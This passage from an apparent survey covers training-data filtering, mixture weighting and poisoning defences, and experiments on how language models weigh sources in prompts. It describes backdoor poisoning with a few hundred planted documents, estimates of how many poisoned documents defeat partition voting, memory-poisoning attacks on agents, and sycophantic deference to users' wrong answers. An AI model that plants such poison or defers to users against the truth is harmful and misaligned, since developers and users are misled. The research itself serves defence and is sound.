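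Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters on web text that a classifier had selected using a reference set of good examples. Stricter selection generally improved the models' answers to school science questions, but with most reference sets it eventually made them worse at predicting the reference set itself. The classifier seems to have helped mainly by removing pages typical of the worst of the web, and less by finding pages that resembled the good examples.

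Nait Saada and colleagues also proposed a stricter test of quality. If one set of documents is cleaner than another, a model trained on the cleaner set should do better even at predicting the dirtier one, because clean text is easier to learn from. This held when they corrupted documents on purpose, but not when classifiers selected the documents. They conclude that the classifiers' scores are closer to a measure of style or subject.

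Restyling a page is an easy way to raise its score without improving its content. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same. The average scores from three widely available classifiers, which rate educational value from 0 to 5, rose from about 1.2 to between 1.5 and 1.6. Depending on the classifier, 5 to 7% of the pages rose from below the usual cutoff of 3 to above it. For the one classifier they tested by subject, the average rose in all 26 subjects.

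Part of the problem is the training labels, which came from a larger language model. When students rated 100 of the pages by the same written criteria, their scores were on average 0.77 points lower than a language model's. The sample favoured pages whose scores had changed most after rewriting, so the gap is probably smaller for ordinary pages. These classifiers also read at most 512 tokens, or about 400 words, so they would usually miss a comment planted at the bottom of a long article.

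Newer classifiers agree much better with judgements of quality. Reflection AI had a strong language model label several hundred thousand documents and trained its own classifier on the labels. It then compared this classifier with two older ones on a small set of difficult cases, such as well-written pages on taboo subjects. Given one good page and one bad page, the new classifier would score the good one higher 91% of the time, compared with 65% and 52% for the older two and 50% for guessing. But the company chose between classifiers mainly by how efficiently a model learned from the text they selected, and none of its tests separately measured whether the claims on a page were true.

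The survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) finds that newer measures of data quality mainly concern how useful text is for training.

Four- and five-year-olds give more weight to an informant's accuracy than to a native accent. A quality classifier scores surface features of a text, which are comparable to an accent, and has no record of the source's accuracy that could outweigh them.

### Choosing the weights

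After filtering, developers decide how much each source should count. If Dₛ is the set of documents from source s and wₛ is its weight, the training loss becomes

L(w) = −Σₛ wₛ Σ log p̂(x), with the inner sum over all x in Dₛ.

Filtering is the special case in which every weight is 0 or 1.

DoReMi, which researchers at Google and Stanford published in 2023, was an early method for choosing weights automatically. They trained one small model on an initial mixture, then a second with extra weight on the sources it predicted much worse than the first model did. They used the average source weights from the second model's training to set the mixture for a large model. Pure noise gains little weight because neither model can predict it, but a source of consistent falsehoods could gain weight because a model can learn to predict those.

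Current practice aims more directly at test scores. The Olmo 3 developers trained many models with only 30 million parameters, each on a different random mixture. They measured how well each model predicted the correct answers to many benchmark questions, and fitted equations that predict these results from each source's share of the mixture. Then they searched for the mixture with the best predicted average, while repeating no source more than about four to seven times. The table shows the result.

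| Source | Tokens available | Tokens in the mixture | Average times used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 0.55 |
| Scientific PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 0.83 |
| Program code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 3.0 |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 4.5 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.68 |

The mixture used mathematical web pages more than six times as often as encyclopedia text, which made up 0.04% of the total. The developers' benchmarks included a lot of mathematics and code, and more text of those kinds improves the scores, so the difference doesn't show that the developers consider Wikipedia unreliable.

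Weights chosen in this way depend somewhat on truth, because a source that contradicted the answers to many benchmark questions would lower the predicted scores and lose weight. But most false claims concern things that no benchmark tests. The method also set weights for web pages by topic, then adjusted them by quality score, so a careful website and a careless one could get the same weight if they covered the same topic in a similar style.

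Filtering with classifiers can also increase the share of benchmark questions in the training data. *Gaperon* (2025) mixed 35 benchmark questions into about 100,000 ordinary web documents and found that some classifiers ranked them near the top. If a developer kept only the top 5% of documents as ranked by one popular classifier, any batch of training text would be about 20 times as likely to contain such a question.

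Choosing weights by benchmark results is like choosing a tutor by how much pupils' exam marks improve. This is a kind of track record, but it does not measure how often the tutor's own statements were right.

### Removing a whole subject

Filtering works well when the unwanted text has a recognisable vocabulary. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, or 8.42% of the pretraining documents.

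The filtered models did no better than guessing on questions about the removed material when they had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives. They showed no loss on tests of unrelated knowledge. They remained substantially less knowledgeable about the removed material even after 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the missing kind of text. Safeguards that developers add after training have typically failed within a few hundred steps of further training.

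The filtered models could still use the information when it appeared in the prompt. Filtering therefore controls what a model learns in training but not what it accepts from a web page it reads later.

The success doesn't carry over easily to false claims, because a false statement about an agency's budget uses the same words as a true one. Filtering by a list of terms could remove every document on the subject, but the model would then be ignorant instead of misinformed. Such filtering bears little resemblance to how a listener judges a speaker.

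O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false documents about the dangerous material, hoping to make the missing knowledge harder to restore. The documents gave no clear benefit beyond filtering, and further training on them often improved the models' scores. The researchers suspect that the documents, which a model had rewritten one at a time, did not form a coherent false picture. By contrast, the synthetic documents that changed beliefs in Slocum and colleagues' experiments all described the same invented world.

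### Provenance records and signatures

A provenance record shows where a document came from and how it reached the dataset. It might contain the web address, the date the document was collected, a hash of the text and a list of the programs that have altered it since. If a website turns out to belong to a propaganda network, a developer with good records can find all its pages, along with any synthetic text that a model produced from them. The developer can also compare hashes to check whether a page has changed since someone last inspected it.

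A digital signature makes part of this record hard to forge. The publisher computes the signature from the text and a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed exactly this text, but not that the text is true, since a propaganda site can sign its articles as easily as a newspaper can. A publisher that signs a whole page may also be signing strangers' comments. A developer who accepted only signed pages would lose the large part of the web that is unsigned.

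Once a model has learned from a document, tracing a claim back to it is harder. Pang, Gu and colleagues (2025) distinguish two approaches in *Large Language Model Sourcing*. Developers can put detectable markers into the training data and look for them in the model's answers, which gives a clear attribution if the markers survive training. Alternatively, they can estimate after training which examples most influenced an answer. This works for existing models but gives only a probability.

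Either approach may show where an answer came from, but not whether it is right. A provenance record keeps track of sources, which people often forget. Someone still has to work out how reliable each source has been, but without the record that judgement could not be applied to an answer.

### Comparing sources with a trusted sample

A developer who has a small amount of trusted data can use it to check data from other sources. In *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, Konstantinov and Lampert (2019) consider a learner with a small trusted reference set and several outside sources, any number of which may be corrupt. They measure each source's discrepancy, which is the largest gap, across all the models the learner might choose, between a model's average loss on that source and its average loss on the task of interest.

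Their main theorem limits how badly the trained model can do. With high probability, its loss on the task exceeds the lowest possible loss by at most the sum of three amounts. One depends on how flexible the models are. Another is twice the average discrepancy of the sources, where each source counts according to its weight. The last grows when most of the weight rests on only a few examples. Since the weights have little effect on the first amount, the method chooses them to minimise the others:

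Σₛ αₛdₛ + λ√(Σₛ αₛ²/mₛ).

Here αₛ is source s's share of the total weight, mₛ is its number of examples, and λ sets how much using plenty of data matters.

Suppose the trusted set has 100 examples and a discrepancy of 0. Sources A and B each have 10,000 examples, with discrepancies of 0.02 and 0.5 respectively. With λ = 1, using only the trusted set gives a total of 0.10, using A alone gives 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.03, and dividing the weight equally between A and B gives about 0.27. The best choice puts nearly all the weight on A, even though it is slightly unreliable, because 100 perfect examples are too few to learn from.

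In classification experiments, the method did better than training on all the data or on the trusted set alone, for every type and amount of corruption that Konstantinov and Lampert tried. They did not test it on models that generate text.

The learner needs a reference set of answers it can already rely on, just as a child judges an adult by how well they name familiar objects. If the reference set is wrong, the method will favour sources that share its errors. The method can also penalise an honest source for covering a subject that the reference set leaves out, because it measures how much a source differs from the set, not whether the source is wrong.

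Its greater weakness against poisoning is that it works with averages. Suppose an attacker plants 250 documents in a source of one million. If the loss on each document has an upper limit, the planted ones can change the source's average loss by at most 0.025% of that limit. The source would keep almost all its weight, yet 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in the models that Souly and colleagues trained.

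### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Another defence limits how much any one document can affect the answer, without trying to find the bad ones. The developer divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and uses their most common answer. A poisoned document can influence only the model trained on the part that contains it.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) builds on a rule from Levine and Feizi. The rule pessimistically assumes that a single poisoned document gives the attacker complete control over a model's vote. Under this assumption, k poisoned documents cannot change the result if the winning answer leads the runner-up by at least 2k + 1 votes.

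If 500 models vote on the agency's budget, and 400 give the true figure of "11 billion" while 100 answer "9.5 billion", the true figure leads by 300 votes. Each poisoned document that turns a vote from the true figure to the false one reduces that lead by 2. After 149 such documents the true figure still wins, by 251 to 249, but one more would produce a tie. If all 500 models had given the true figure at the start, it would still win after 249.

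That is one fewer than the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' attack, but the guarantee assumes that a single poisoned document is enough to control a model. If it instead took 250 documents in a model's own partition to control it, an attacker would need about 62,750 to control 251 models in the vote. This is a rough estimate, because the models in a vote would be trained on far less text than those Souly and colleagues attacked.

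The developer could also put everything from one website into the same partition, so that the website could affect at most one vote, however many pages it published. An attacker would then need many websites instead of many pages, which is harder but possible for a network like Pravda.

The vote is a form of consensus, and in one way it is better than the majorities that children follow, because no two models are trained on the same documents. But voting does not detect when documents in different partitions repeat the same original claim. It also seems hard to keep voting from discarding a fact that appears in only one document, because only one model can learn the fact and the other 499 will outvote that model.

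### Certificates for generated text

Ghitu and Wicker use the term "certificate" for the number of changes the method is guaranteed to tolerate. They tested the method on a dataset of 50,000 examples that teach a model which software tool to use for a request. They split the data into 500 partitions of 100 examples and fine-tuned a copy of a 1-billion-parameter model on each. The combined models chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the original model. In the median case, an attacker would have to alter at least 249 examples, or about 0.5% of the data, to change the tool chosen by vote.

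Guarantees for longer text are much weaker, because changing one token can change everything that follows. One test split examples showing which responses people preferred into 20 partitions. Simple voting guaranteed about the first six tokens of a response against one poisoned example, but half a token or less on average against nine. A more elaborate voting rule raised these figures to about eight tokens and one token, respectively.

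It is easier to guarantee that an attacker can't make the model give one particular harmful response. This guarantee held for 20 to 25 tokens against one poisoned example, and for 8 or 9 tokens against nine poisoned examples. If the attack had to succeed on several prompts at once, the guarantee held for more than 20 tokens even against nine.

Voting did better against a real attack than these figures suggest. When the researchers altered 10% of the preference data to make models mention a chosen subject such as Tesla, the attack worked up to 48.9% of the time on a single model and, in the same test, 5.7% of the time on the combined models.

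The certificates cover only the data used for fine-tuning. All the models in a vote start as copies of the same pretrained model, so a false belief or backdoor from pretraining could affect every vote. Protecting pretraining the same way would mean pretraining hundreds of models, each on a small part of the data. Ghitu and Wicker also list backdoors with triggers among the problems that remain open. Running 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor raised the time for an answer from 0.3 to 150 seconds. Running them in parallel would bring it back to 0.3 seconds but would need far more hardware.

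Honest models can also lose a vote by wording the same answer differently. If seven models give the true budget in seven different phrasings and three poisoned models use identical words for the false one, a program that counts exact matches will pick the false figure. Consistency therefore helps an attacker in a vote, as it does in ordinary training. *SMSR* (2026) measured this problem in attacks on the stored memories of AI agents. The attack succeeded in 93.3% of trials when the program counted exact wording, and in 37.8% of a larger number of trials when it compared the verdicts in the answers instead.

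Some poison survives data-level defences, and Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, advise combining provenance records with audits of both the dataset and the finished model. Defences that act after training usually need trusted data as well. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* that these defences use a small clean dataset to detect a poisoned model, recognise poisoned inputs or restore normal behaviour.

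## Do models weigh sources sensibly when they read them in a prompt?

Even a model trained on carefully filtered text may search the web and find an encyclopedia article and a forum post that disagree, and it then has to choose between them as it answers. To learn which clues a model uses, such as a source's track record or its agreement with other sources, researchers vary one clue in the prompt and measure how much the answer changes.

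### Track records

*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* gave six models a 20-week log of river-level forecasts by two people in an invented village. One forecaster had been right 18 times and the other 10. The models then rated how likely various claims were to be true, from 0 to 100. The table shows how many points higher they rated a claim when it came from the better forecaster.

| Model | New river forecasts | Natural explanations | Spiritual explanations |
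|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 24.5 | 0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 | 22.7 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 20.2 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.2 | 30.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.1 | 18.2 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

All six models trusted the better forecaster more on new forecasts. The Beta calculation puts the two forecasters' accuracy at 86% and 50%, so a careful reasoner who began undecided would show a gap of 36 points. Sonnet came closest to that gap, while GPT-5 and Llama used the record much less.

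The last two columns concern explanations of events in the village. One natural explanation for a recurring summer fever was the goat pens, and a spiritual one was the spirits of the burial ground. Five models gave more credence to the better forecaster's natural explanations, but hardly any did so for spiritual ones.

One reason the better forecaster gained so little on spiritual claims could be that the models rated those claims at 7 or below when nobody endorsed them. But if the forecasting record were relevant, an endorsement from a source with 86% accuracy should raise a claim's probability from 5% to about 25%. In another version, each model played a lifelong villager in a place where spirits exist, and the starting ratings rose to between 26 and 63. Haiku, Sonnet and GPT-5 still gave the better forecaster only 5 to 9 extra points on spiritual explanations, compared with 25 to 27 on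 natural ones. In Qwen the difference disappeared. Giving little extra credit on spiritual explanations seems sensible, since skill at predicting a river is no sign of knowing about spirits. That skill is also only a weak sign of knowing what causes fevers, so the models may have given too much credit on natural explanations.

How a forecaster explained their method also mattered. When the better forecaster credited a river spirit instead of a measuring post, every model gave their record on natural explanations about 5 to 18 points less weight, even though the log was the same.

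Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, made 13 models choose between two sources that contradicted each other. One source had been right in 7 of 8 earlier reports and the other in 4 of 8. The researchers then swapped only the two histories in the prompt. A careful reasoner with nothing else to go on would always choose the source with the better record, so the swap should reverse every choice, an effect of 100 points.

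| Model | Correctly named the better source | Effect of swapping the histories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99.7% | 4 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points |

These seven models could nearly always identify the source with the better record, but several did not use that record when choosing. The other six, from the open Qwen3.5 and InternVL3.5 families, showed effects below 9 points or gave too few usable answers. Some models responded more to irrelevant features than to the sources' records. Changing the order of the reports moved Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 44 points, while swapping the sources' histories moved them by less than 1 point.

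Changing the prompt helped some models. Restating the facts about each source raised the effect of the swap in Qwen3.5-27B from 1 point to 26. Setting the facts out as a structured record and adding a general rule for weighing evidence raised it to 64. The same changes did not change how the smaller Qwen3.5-9B used the histories.

### Stated accuracy

A prompt can also state how accurate a source is. Guo and colleagues tested this with four-option questions on two small models, Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B. They told the models that a predictor was right a certain percentage of the time and otherwise picked one of the three wrong answers at random, then gave the predictor's answer. The table shows how often the models chose that answer.

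| Stated accuracy | Careful reasoner | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction given | 49% | 49% | 49% |
| 0% | 0% | 73% | 79% |
| 25% | 49% | 72% | 85% |
| 100% | 100% | 78% | 96% |

Both models became much more likely to choose an answer when a predictor that is never right predicted it, even though that prediction rules the answer out. They did understand direct denials, and moved away from an answer when the prompt said that a professor thought it was *not* correct. They seem not to have inferred that an answer must be wrong if its source is always wrong. Three-year-olds had a similar difficulty when an adult repeatedly named the wrong hiding place for a sticker.

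Both models took some account of the source. On average, a professor's suggestion multiplied the odds of the suggested answer by about 47 in Qwen and 31 in Gemma. A suggestion from the user's dog multiplied them by 11 and 8, though it should have left them unchanged, since a dog's opinion is no evidence about an exam question. A suggestion from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" multiplied them by about 1.6 in both models.

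Guo and colleagues suggest that the cause may be training that rewards models for following hints. They trained a small artificial model with such rewards, which were the same whether or not the source of the hint was informative. The model learned to follow the uninformative source too, though less than the informative one. This shows that such training could produce the behaviour, but not that it did in Qwen or Gemma.

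Larger models vary widely in how often they adopt a source's wrong answer. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* added a wrong answer from an outside source to exam questions in five languages. The table shows how often models switched to that answer after first answering correctly.

| Model | Source right 20% of the time | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
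| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

Switching can be reasonable even when it leads to a wrong answer. Suppose a question has ten options and a model is 90% sure of the right one, with the other nine equally unlikely. If a source that is right 90% of the time names one of those nine, the model should consider the two answers equally likely. If it is less than 90% sure, it should switch. Without a suggestion, the four models answered 43 to 59% of the questions correctly, so some of their correct answers were probably guesses. Gemma's 58.6% may therefore be closer to good judgement than GPT-5.4's 9.6%. Qwen3-32B's behaviour is harder to defend, because it followed a poor source as often as a good one.

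Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested four newer models (Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna). The researchers turned off extended reasoning where they could, so the models mostly answered without working through the problem. The models adopted a source's wrong answer more often as the source's stated accuracy rose from 20% to 90%.

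### Claims that cannot be true

A careful reader also checks whether a source's claims make sense. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) ran more than a million trials to test whether six models do this. In each trial, a model read a workplace conversation in which four sources gave conflicting estimates of a figure, such as the share of customers a company keeps. The model then gave its own estimate.

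Sometimes one source supported its estimate with an impossible statistic. In one case, it reported a 95% confidence interval (the range that should usually contain the true figure) of 74.97% to 75.03% from a sample of 2,400. The correct interval would be about 3.5 percentage points wide, almost 60 times as wide.

Every model identified the flaw in at least 95% of its reviews when the researchers showed it this claim alone and asked for a statistical review, but the claim still influenced the models when it was part of a conversation. Adding impossible statistics to a description of a sound method increased a source's influence about 74% as much as adding valid ones did. A careful reasoner would give the source no extra credit for the impossible statistics, and might trust it less on everything else.

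Other flaws were harder to spot even in isolation. No model recognised an impossible significance test in marketing data more than 23% of the time, and GPT-5.4 caught an implausibly strong correlation in health data only 20% of the time. Under the review prompt, the models also criticised every valid claim, so they identified specific flaws well but did not separate good claims from bad ones.

Some models identified the problem while combining the sources but still relied on the claim. In its written reasoning, Sonnet 4.5 questioned the impossible interval in 29% of trials, and in about half of those it still endorsed the source. But in most trials the models never raised the problem. Simple classifiers applied to the internal activity of Qwen and OLMo could distinguish valid statistics from impossible ones when a claim stood alone, but did little better than chance when the claim was part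 of a conversation. This suggests that these two models mostly don't check whether statistics are possible when they combine sources.

Pradhan and Goley also gave the models a checklist of the exact statistical errors to look for. The table shows how far a model moved its estimate towards that of a source that disagreed with the other three. A value of 0 means the model followed the other three sources, and 1 means it adopted the lone source's estimate.

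| Model | Impossible statistics | Valid statistics | Impossible, with checklist | Valid, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B Think | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

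With the checklist, the gap in trust between valid and impossible statistics widened in all six models, from 0.01 to 0.22 in Opus 4.5 and from 0.10 to 0.28 in GPT-5.4. The paper concludes that the checklist produced blanket scepticism, because the models that trusted impossible statistics less also trusted valid ones less, but this undersells the result. The checklist would still be of limited use in practice, because whoever writes it has to know in advance what kind of error to expect.

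### Agreement and shared origins

Models can be swayed more by an expert than by a majority. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, the prompt attributed a wrong answer either to most people or to a subject expert. Models that had first answered correctly switched to that answer in 12.5% of cases for the majority and 41.1% for the expert. The difference was largest in Gemma, at 9% and 66%. This ranking makes sense because an expert is usually the better guide on a difficult exam question, although nothing in the prompt showed that the expert was real.

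Agreement should count for more when the reports are independent. Zhang and colleagues compared two speakers passing on the same observation with two speakers who each had a separate one. Switching from the shared observation to separate ones moved GPT-5.4's choices by 75 points, Qwen3.5-27B's by 59 and GPT-6 Sol's by 42. Repeating a single report moved Qwen3.5-27B's choices by only 2 points, and having a second speaker pass it on moved them by 6. Many adults fail to discount news articles that share one primary source, so these models did better than people often do. But the prompts stated where each report came from, which web pages rarely do.

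How much the models responded to sources' independence also depended on the situation. In one set of scenarios that also varied the sources' histories and the quality of their evidence, independence shifted GPT-5.4's choices by 70 points and Claude Opus 4.7's by 55, but GPT-6 Sol's by less than 1. GPT-6 Sol made the fullest use of track records, so a model that uses one clue well won't necessarily use others well.

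### The user as a source

The user is also a source. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. Researchers often explain it as an attempt to win approval, but Shapira and colleagues argue that much of it comes from a more general tendency to revise answers in response to whatever the prompt says.

Researchers added a wrong answer to questions that the models could answer correctly, and varied the source that backed it. The models changed their answers more often for an expert, a textbook, several independent sources or a lookup tool than for the user, and more often for the user than for an unnamed third party. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided more often with the source. It made little difference whether the user or only a private grader would see the response, which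 is hard to explain if the models were mainly seeking approval.

In a further test, half of the suggestions were correct and would have fixed a mistake. Claude Opus 5 accepted 21% of suggestions from users and 27% from sources described as trustworthy, while Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 78% and 98% respectively. Opus 5 must therefore have rejected at least 46% of the trustworthy sources' correct suggestions, and Sonnet 5 must have accepted at least 96% of their wrong ones. Opus 5 would score better on a test that measured only sycophancy, even though it often rejected correct suggestions.

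Making a model less sycophantic can also make it less responsive to sources other than the user. System prompts that warned models only about deferring to users had this effect. In two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, the researchers found 1,000 parameters that supported sycophancy and set them to zero. The models then agreed with users less, but also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. When the researchers repeated the search using only examples with reliable sources, about a third of the parameters they found were the same. In these models, at least, taking advice and giving in to users depend partly on the same parameters.

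### Names and reputations

Most real sources come with a name rather than a score. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, showed twelve models pairs of news stories or research papers with the same content but different source names, and asked which was better. The models were fairly small, such as GPT-4.1-Mini and Llama 3.1 8B, and came from OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The larger ones strongly preferred some sources over others, and their preferences were similar across developers.

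Some preferences suited the subject. Models chose *The New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for health papers but only 19% for computer vision papers. Other preferences changed with how the prompt described the same source. GPT-4.1-Nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time when the prompt gave its name, but 53% when the prompt gave its handle on X. Models' preferences also differed depending on whether the prompt gave a source's age or its founding year.

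An outlet's name could also influence models more than an article's content. Khan and colleagues gave the models real articles about 3,855 news events, with one article per event from each of a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Most models favoured the left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names, the models' choices shifted with the names. Telling the models not to favour any source had little effect.

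*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) found that a source's reliability had almost no effect on how models revised a number. In its benchmark, Learn2Discern, a model first gives a figure, such as the percentage of Americans who viewed God as a judge in 1973. The model is then told that one of 132 news sites gives a different figure, and it answers again. The researchers ran about 670,000 trials with 13 models, including GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

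When two sites made the same claim, the more reliable one moved a model's answer further only 51 to 52% of the time, where chance is 50%. The size of the change had an average correlation of 0.03 with the site's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity, so the models responded slightly more to how well known a site was than to how reliable it was.

To find out why, Ashkinaze and colleagues asked the models to rate each site before revising their answers. The ratings correlated at 0.41 with the sites' real reliability, so the models had some idea of which sites were better but often misjudged them. The size of the revisions correlated at 0.46 with these ratings, so the models only partly followed their own judgements. Asking for a rating first made them rely more on the better sites, but the correlation between revision size and real reliability rose only to 0.09.

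Models can do better when their only task is to rate sources. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025) reports that three models agreed with NewsGuard on 85 to 97% of the outlets it considers unreliable, but tended to misclassify right-leaning outlets as unreliable.

Khan's and Ashkinaze's results differ partly because the researchers asked different questions. When two stories are identical, only the source's name distinguishes them, and a question about journalistic quality draws attention to that name in a way that a question about a statistic does not. A news site's general reputation is also weak evidence about an obscure statistic from 1973, so the ideal effect in Learn2Discern may not be very large, though it should be clearly above zero.

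### Scientists and spiritual leaders

A source's role can matter as much as its name. In a 2022 study, Hoogeveen and colleagues asked 10,195 people in 24 countries to judge obscure New Age statements attributed to either a physicist or a spiritual leader. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* gave the same task to six models and compared their responses with those of 301 of these people. The people gave the physicist's statements a credibility rating of 4.34 out of 7 and the spiritual leader's 3.69.

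The models mostly had the opposite preference. Each model answered once as itself and once in the role of the human participants, giving twelve comparisons. The spiritual leader scored higher in ten of these, and the scores were almost equal in the other two. When the researcher replaced the New Age vocabulary with physics terms such as "entropy", the scientist scored higher in ten of the twelve.

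The models' ratings seem to have depended on who would normally talk this way, whereas people gave the scientist more credit even outside physics. Neither approach is sound here, because both sets of statements were meaningless and deserved little credit no matter who said them. Each set also had only two statements, so other wording might give different results.

Models also distinguished religion from science more sharply than people did when an expert admitted ignorance. Hearing a trusted expert call the workings of a religious belief "a mystery" lowered people's confidence in it by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale. The models, playing the same people, changed their ratings by between −0.25 and +0.09. For scientific beliefs, confidence fell by 1.13 points among people and by 1.01 to 1.58 points among the models. Models that play survey participants may therefore fail to revise their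 beliefs as people do, even when their starting beliefs are realistic.

### How firmly a model holds a belief

Two models can give the same answer but need different amounts of evidence to change it. If a coin has come up heads in 1 of 2 tosses or in 32 of 64, the best estimate of the chance of heads on the next toss is 50% either way, but new tosses should change the second estimate much less.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, measured this in nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. They gave each model some earlier tosses, then m new ones, and fitted the model's final estimate with the equation

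estimate = c + aπ + Sκ,

where π is the share of heads in the earlier evidence and κ is the share in the new tosses. The weight of the earlier evidence is then m × a/S, which is the number of new tosses it is worth. For a careful reasoner, 64 earlier tosses have a weight of 64.

The models treated 64 earlier coin tosses as if they were 20 to 53 tosses when they saw every result in order, and as if they were 9 to 151 when they saw only the totals. If half of the earlier tosses were heads and 12 of 16 new ones are, a careful reasoner would raise the estimated chance of heads from 50% to 55%. A model that treated the 64 tosses as 9 would raise it to 66%, and one that treated them as 151 would raise it only to 52%. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest.

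The researchers also replaced the tosses with testimony. The prompt gave a source's accuracy on earlier forecasts, either 55% or 95%, and then the source's estimate for the coin. Llama 3.1 8B did not revise this estimate at all after 16 contradictory tosses. Five other models treated it as worth between 11 and 288 tosses, and most of these weights fell sharply when the researchers asked about the next toss instead of the next hundred. Only Qwen3-32B both gave less weight to the less accurate source at the start and dropped the source's estimate when the tosses contradicted it.

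Li and colleagues suggest that the models work out the weight of their evidence again each time from the text in their context, rather than keeping a count. When three of the models wrote out the counts before answering, they gave 64 tosses a weight of 58 to 67 in either form. Since prompts often describe a source's record as a total, such as "right 18 times out of 20", a model that answers without reasoning may keep trusting that source for much too long or stop trusting it much too soon.

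### Newer models and written reasoning

Some of these results probably don't hold for the strongest models of late 2026. Guo and colleagues found that models followed a source with 0% accuracy, but they tested only models with about 2 billion parameters. Khan and colleagues' models were also small, and the newest model in Learn2Discern was GPT-5. GPT-6 Sol's perfect use of track records suggests that recent models can do much better when the prompt states the evidence about a source. It is less clear whether they also make better use of what they know about real news sites. In Learn2Discern, larger and newer models were better at accepting claims that brought them closer to the truth, but no better at favouring reliable sites.

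Progress has also been uneven. Qwen3.8-27B ignored track records completely, although it is newer than several models that used them. In brief tests by Li and colleagues, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave 64 tosses a weight close to 64 whether the prompt contained the full record or only the totals. GPT-6 Sol gave the totals only 55 to 73% of the weight it gave the full record.

Written reasoning probably helps most when the task is to count or compare records, as with the coin tosses. It is less reliable when the model has to decide what to check. Most of Pradhan and Goley's models reasoned in writing before answering and still gave weight to impossible statistics. The trade-off between resisting users and accepting good advice probably isn't limited to older models, because Shapira and colleagues found it in Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.

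## Can source weighing be trained directly?

Many models can identify the better of two sources but don't use that judgment when they answer. Training might fix that, because a developer can write questions that a model will get right only if it relies on the better source. The first attempts dealt with documents that a system looks up while answering.

### Credibility labels for retrieved documents

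In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection for documents that match a question and adds them to the model's prompt. The standard search ranks documents only by how well they match the question, so it readily returns false articles on the right subject.

In *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) labelled each document's credibility as high, medium or low and fine-tuned models to use the labels. For about 15,000 examples, they gave GPT-3.5 a question, the labelled documents and the correct answer, and had it write an explanation that took the labels into account. The models then learned to write such explanations themselves.

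One test had 480 news questions with four options each. Between half and three-quarters of the articles in the prompt were fakes written by language models. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model answered 20% of the questions correctly without labels and 32% when the prompt labelled the real articles as high credibility and the fakes as low. A fine-tuned Mistral model of the same size answered 61% correctly.

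The training labels reflected only how well a document matched the question, but the labels in this test also reflected how reliable the source was. The model had therefore learned to follow the label, whatever it was based on. This skill should carry over easily to new sources and subjects, as long as someone else has judged the sources correctly.

Later systems try to supply that judgement. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, estimate accuracy without human fact-checkers, using a form of truth discovery. Their system puts the same questions to each source separately and takes a weighted vote on the answers. If there are N sources, one with an estimated accuracy of w gets a weight of

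v = N × w − 1.

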